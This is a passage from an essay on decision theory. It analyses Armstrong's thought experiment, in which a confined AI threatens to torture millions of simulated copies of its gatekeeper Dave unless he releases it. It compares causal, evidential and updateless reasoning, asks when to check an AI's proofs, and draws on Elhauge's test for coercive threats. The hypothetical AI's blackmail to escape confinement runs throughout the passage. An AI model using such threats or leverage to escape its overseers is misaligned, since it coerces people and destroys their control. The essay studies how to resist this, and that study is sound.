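Dave has two fairly good answers to this. If he yields whenever the stakes are high enough, every threatener learns how high to make them. And the loss from yielding is more than 100 if the demand is to release an AI that has just threatened to torture millions of people, because once free it can simulate anyone, including him.

The copies still bear the risk. If Dave is a copy in a trial run that the AI is using to predict the original, his refusal makes the threat not worth sending, and the AI may then end the run. But if he is one of the copies it has already decided to punish, he will suffer for a policy that was supposed to protect him, and he can't tell which kind of copy he is.

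One of Armstrong's readers proposed a way to compensate the simulated copies. Dave promises that once people have built a trustworthy superintelligent AI, he will ask it to simulate this same moment many more times than the confined AI can. Every one of these new copies that refuses will get a surprise party and then a blissful life. If three million copies face torture and three billion face a party, a copy that refuses has only about a one in 1,000 chance of facing torture.

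The proposal is ingenious, but it depends on a future AI with enormous resources agreeing to help, and the confined AI's victims would still suffer. The reader admitted that it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering. The proposal would also start the competition in making duplicates that Elga found uncomfortable.

### Causal and evidential reasoning

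Suppose Dave examines the proof after all, and it convinces him that three million copies of him exist and that each will suffer if it refuses. What he should do then depends on his theory of rational choice.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Dave thinks he is almost certainly a copy, and a copy that says yes saves itself from torture without opening a real door. So he should say yes, unless he cares enormously about the small chance that he is the original. But the original reasons the same way, so he also says yes and opens the real door.

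Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Since all the Daves think alike, Dave's refusal would be strong evidence that three million others are refusing and will suffer for it, while his saying yes would be strong evidence that the AI is about to go free. He has to weigh three billion years of torture against whatever the AI would do once free, and could decide either way.

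Wei Dai favours an "updateless" theory, which evaluates policies without using what one has since learned. A comment on the post about Schelling describes a procedure like this, in which you decide what you would do if some fact X were true and what you would do if it weren't, and only then recall whether X is true. If a policy of refusing would have prevented enough threats, Dave should refuse now, even though the policy failed to prevent this one. Many people will find that hard to accept when they are the ones facing torture.

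The theories disagree less about what to do before seeing the proof. A follower of causal decision theory who expects to give in after seeing a convincing proof has a strong reason not to look, because being known to refuse to look leads to fewer threats. Someone who is sure they would reject the threatener's demand anyway can look safely.

If everyone knows that Dave never checks proofs, even the offer of one is almost no evidence that the copies exist. A bluffer would have little reason to offer a file that Dave might check, but if Dave never checks, the bluffer can send him any meaningless file and call it a proof.

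### Honest deals that need verification

If Dave refused to check anything an AI offered to prove, he would also lose the benefits of honest agreements. For example, an AI might offer to help with safety research in return for computing time, and prove that the program it delivers does what the AI promised. Researchers who study deals between humans and AIs consider credible commitments one of the main requirements for such deals.

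A commenter on Armstrong's story suggested ignoring all threats of blackmail but responding to offers of mutually beneficial trades, which would leave room for these deals. The commenter thought this rule was obviously right but wasn't sure how to derive it. This is hard partly because the same proposal can be described as either an offer or a threat. If you could make 1,000 paperclips for someone who wants them, an offer to make 100 is also a threat to make 900 fewer than you could. Telling the two apart requires a baseline, and readers disagreed about whether "what would happen if each side minded its own business" was a principled one.

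Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, considers a similar problem: why the law condemns some threats of lawful action and allows others. He argues that a threat is coercive if it is contrived, meaning that the threatener would not have carried out the act if threatening it had been impossible. By this test, the threat from Armstrong's AI is coercive unless the AI would have tortured copies of Dave even if it couldn't tell him about it.

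Suppose instead that an AI is already running miserable simulations for its own research and offers to stop if the laboratory gives it a better method. By Elhauge's test this isn't contrived, and Dave has good reason to check whether the simulations exist. A reader in 2010 made the same distinction between an AI that tortures people to blackmail Dave and one that tortures them because it enjoys it. Someone replied that the AI might have chosen to enjoy torture long ago, to have better material for blackmail. Dave would have to ask why the AI has these aims, as well as what it is doing now, and he may not be able to find out.

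The skeptic can often use a simpler rule, which follows from the question that began the exchange in 2010. He can leave a file unopened if he would be better off with the other side unable to prove its claim. This rule lets him ignore a threatener's proof that it has copies of him to torture. He should still examine a seller's proof that its software works, because that proof is useful to him.
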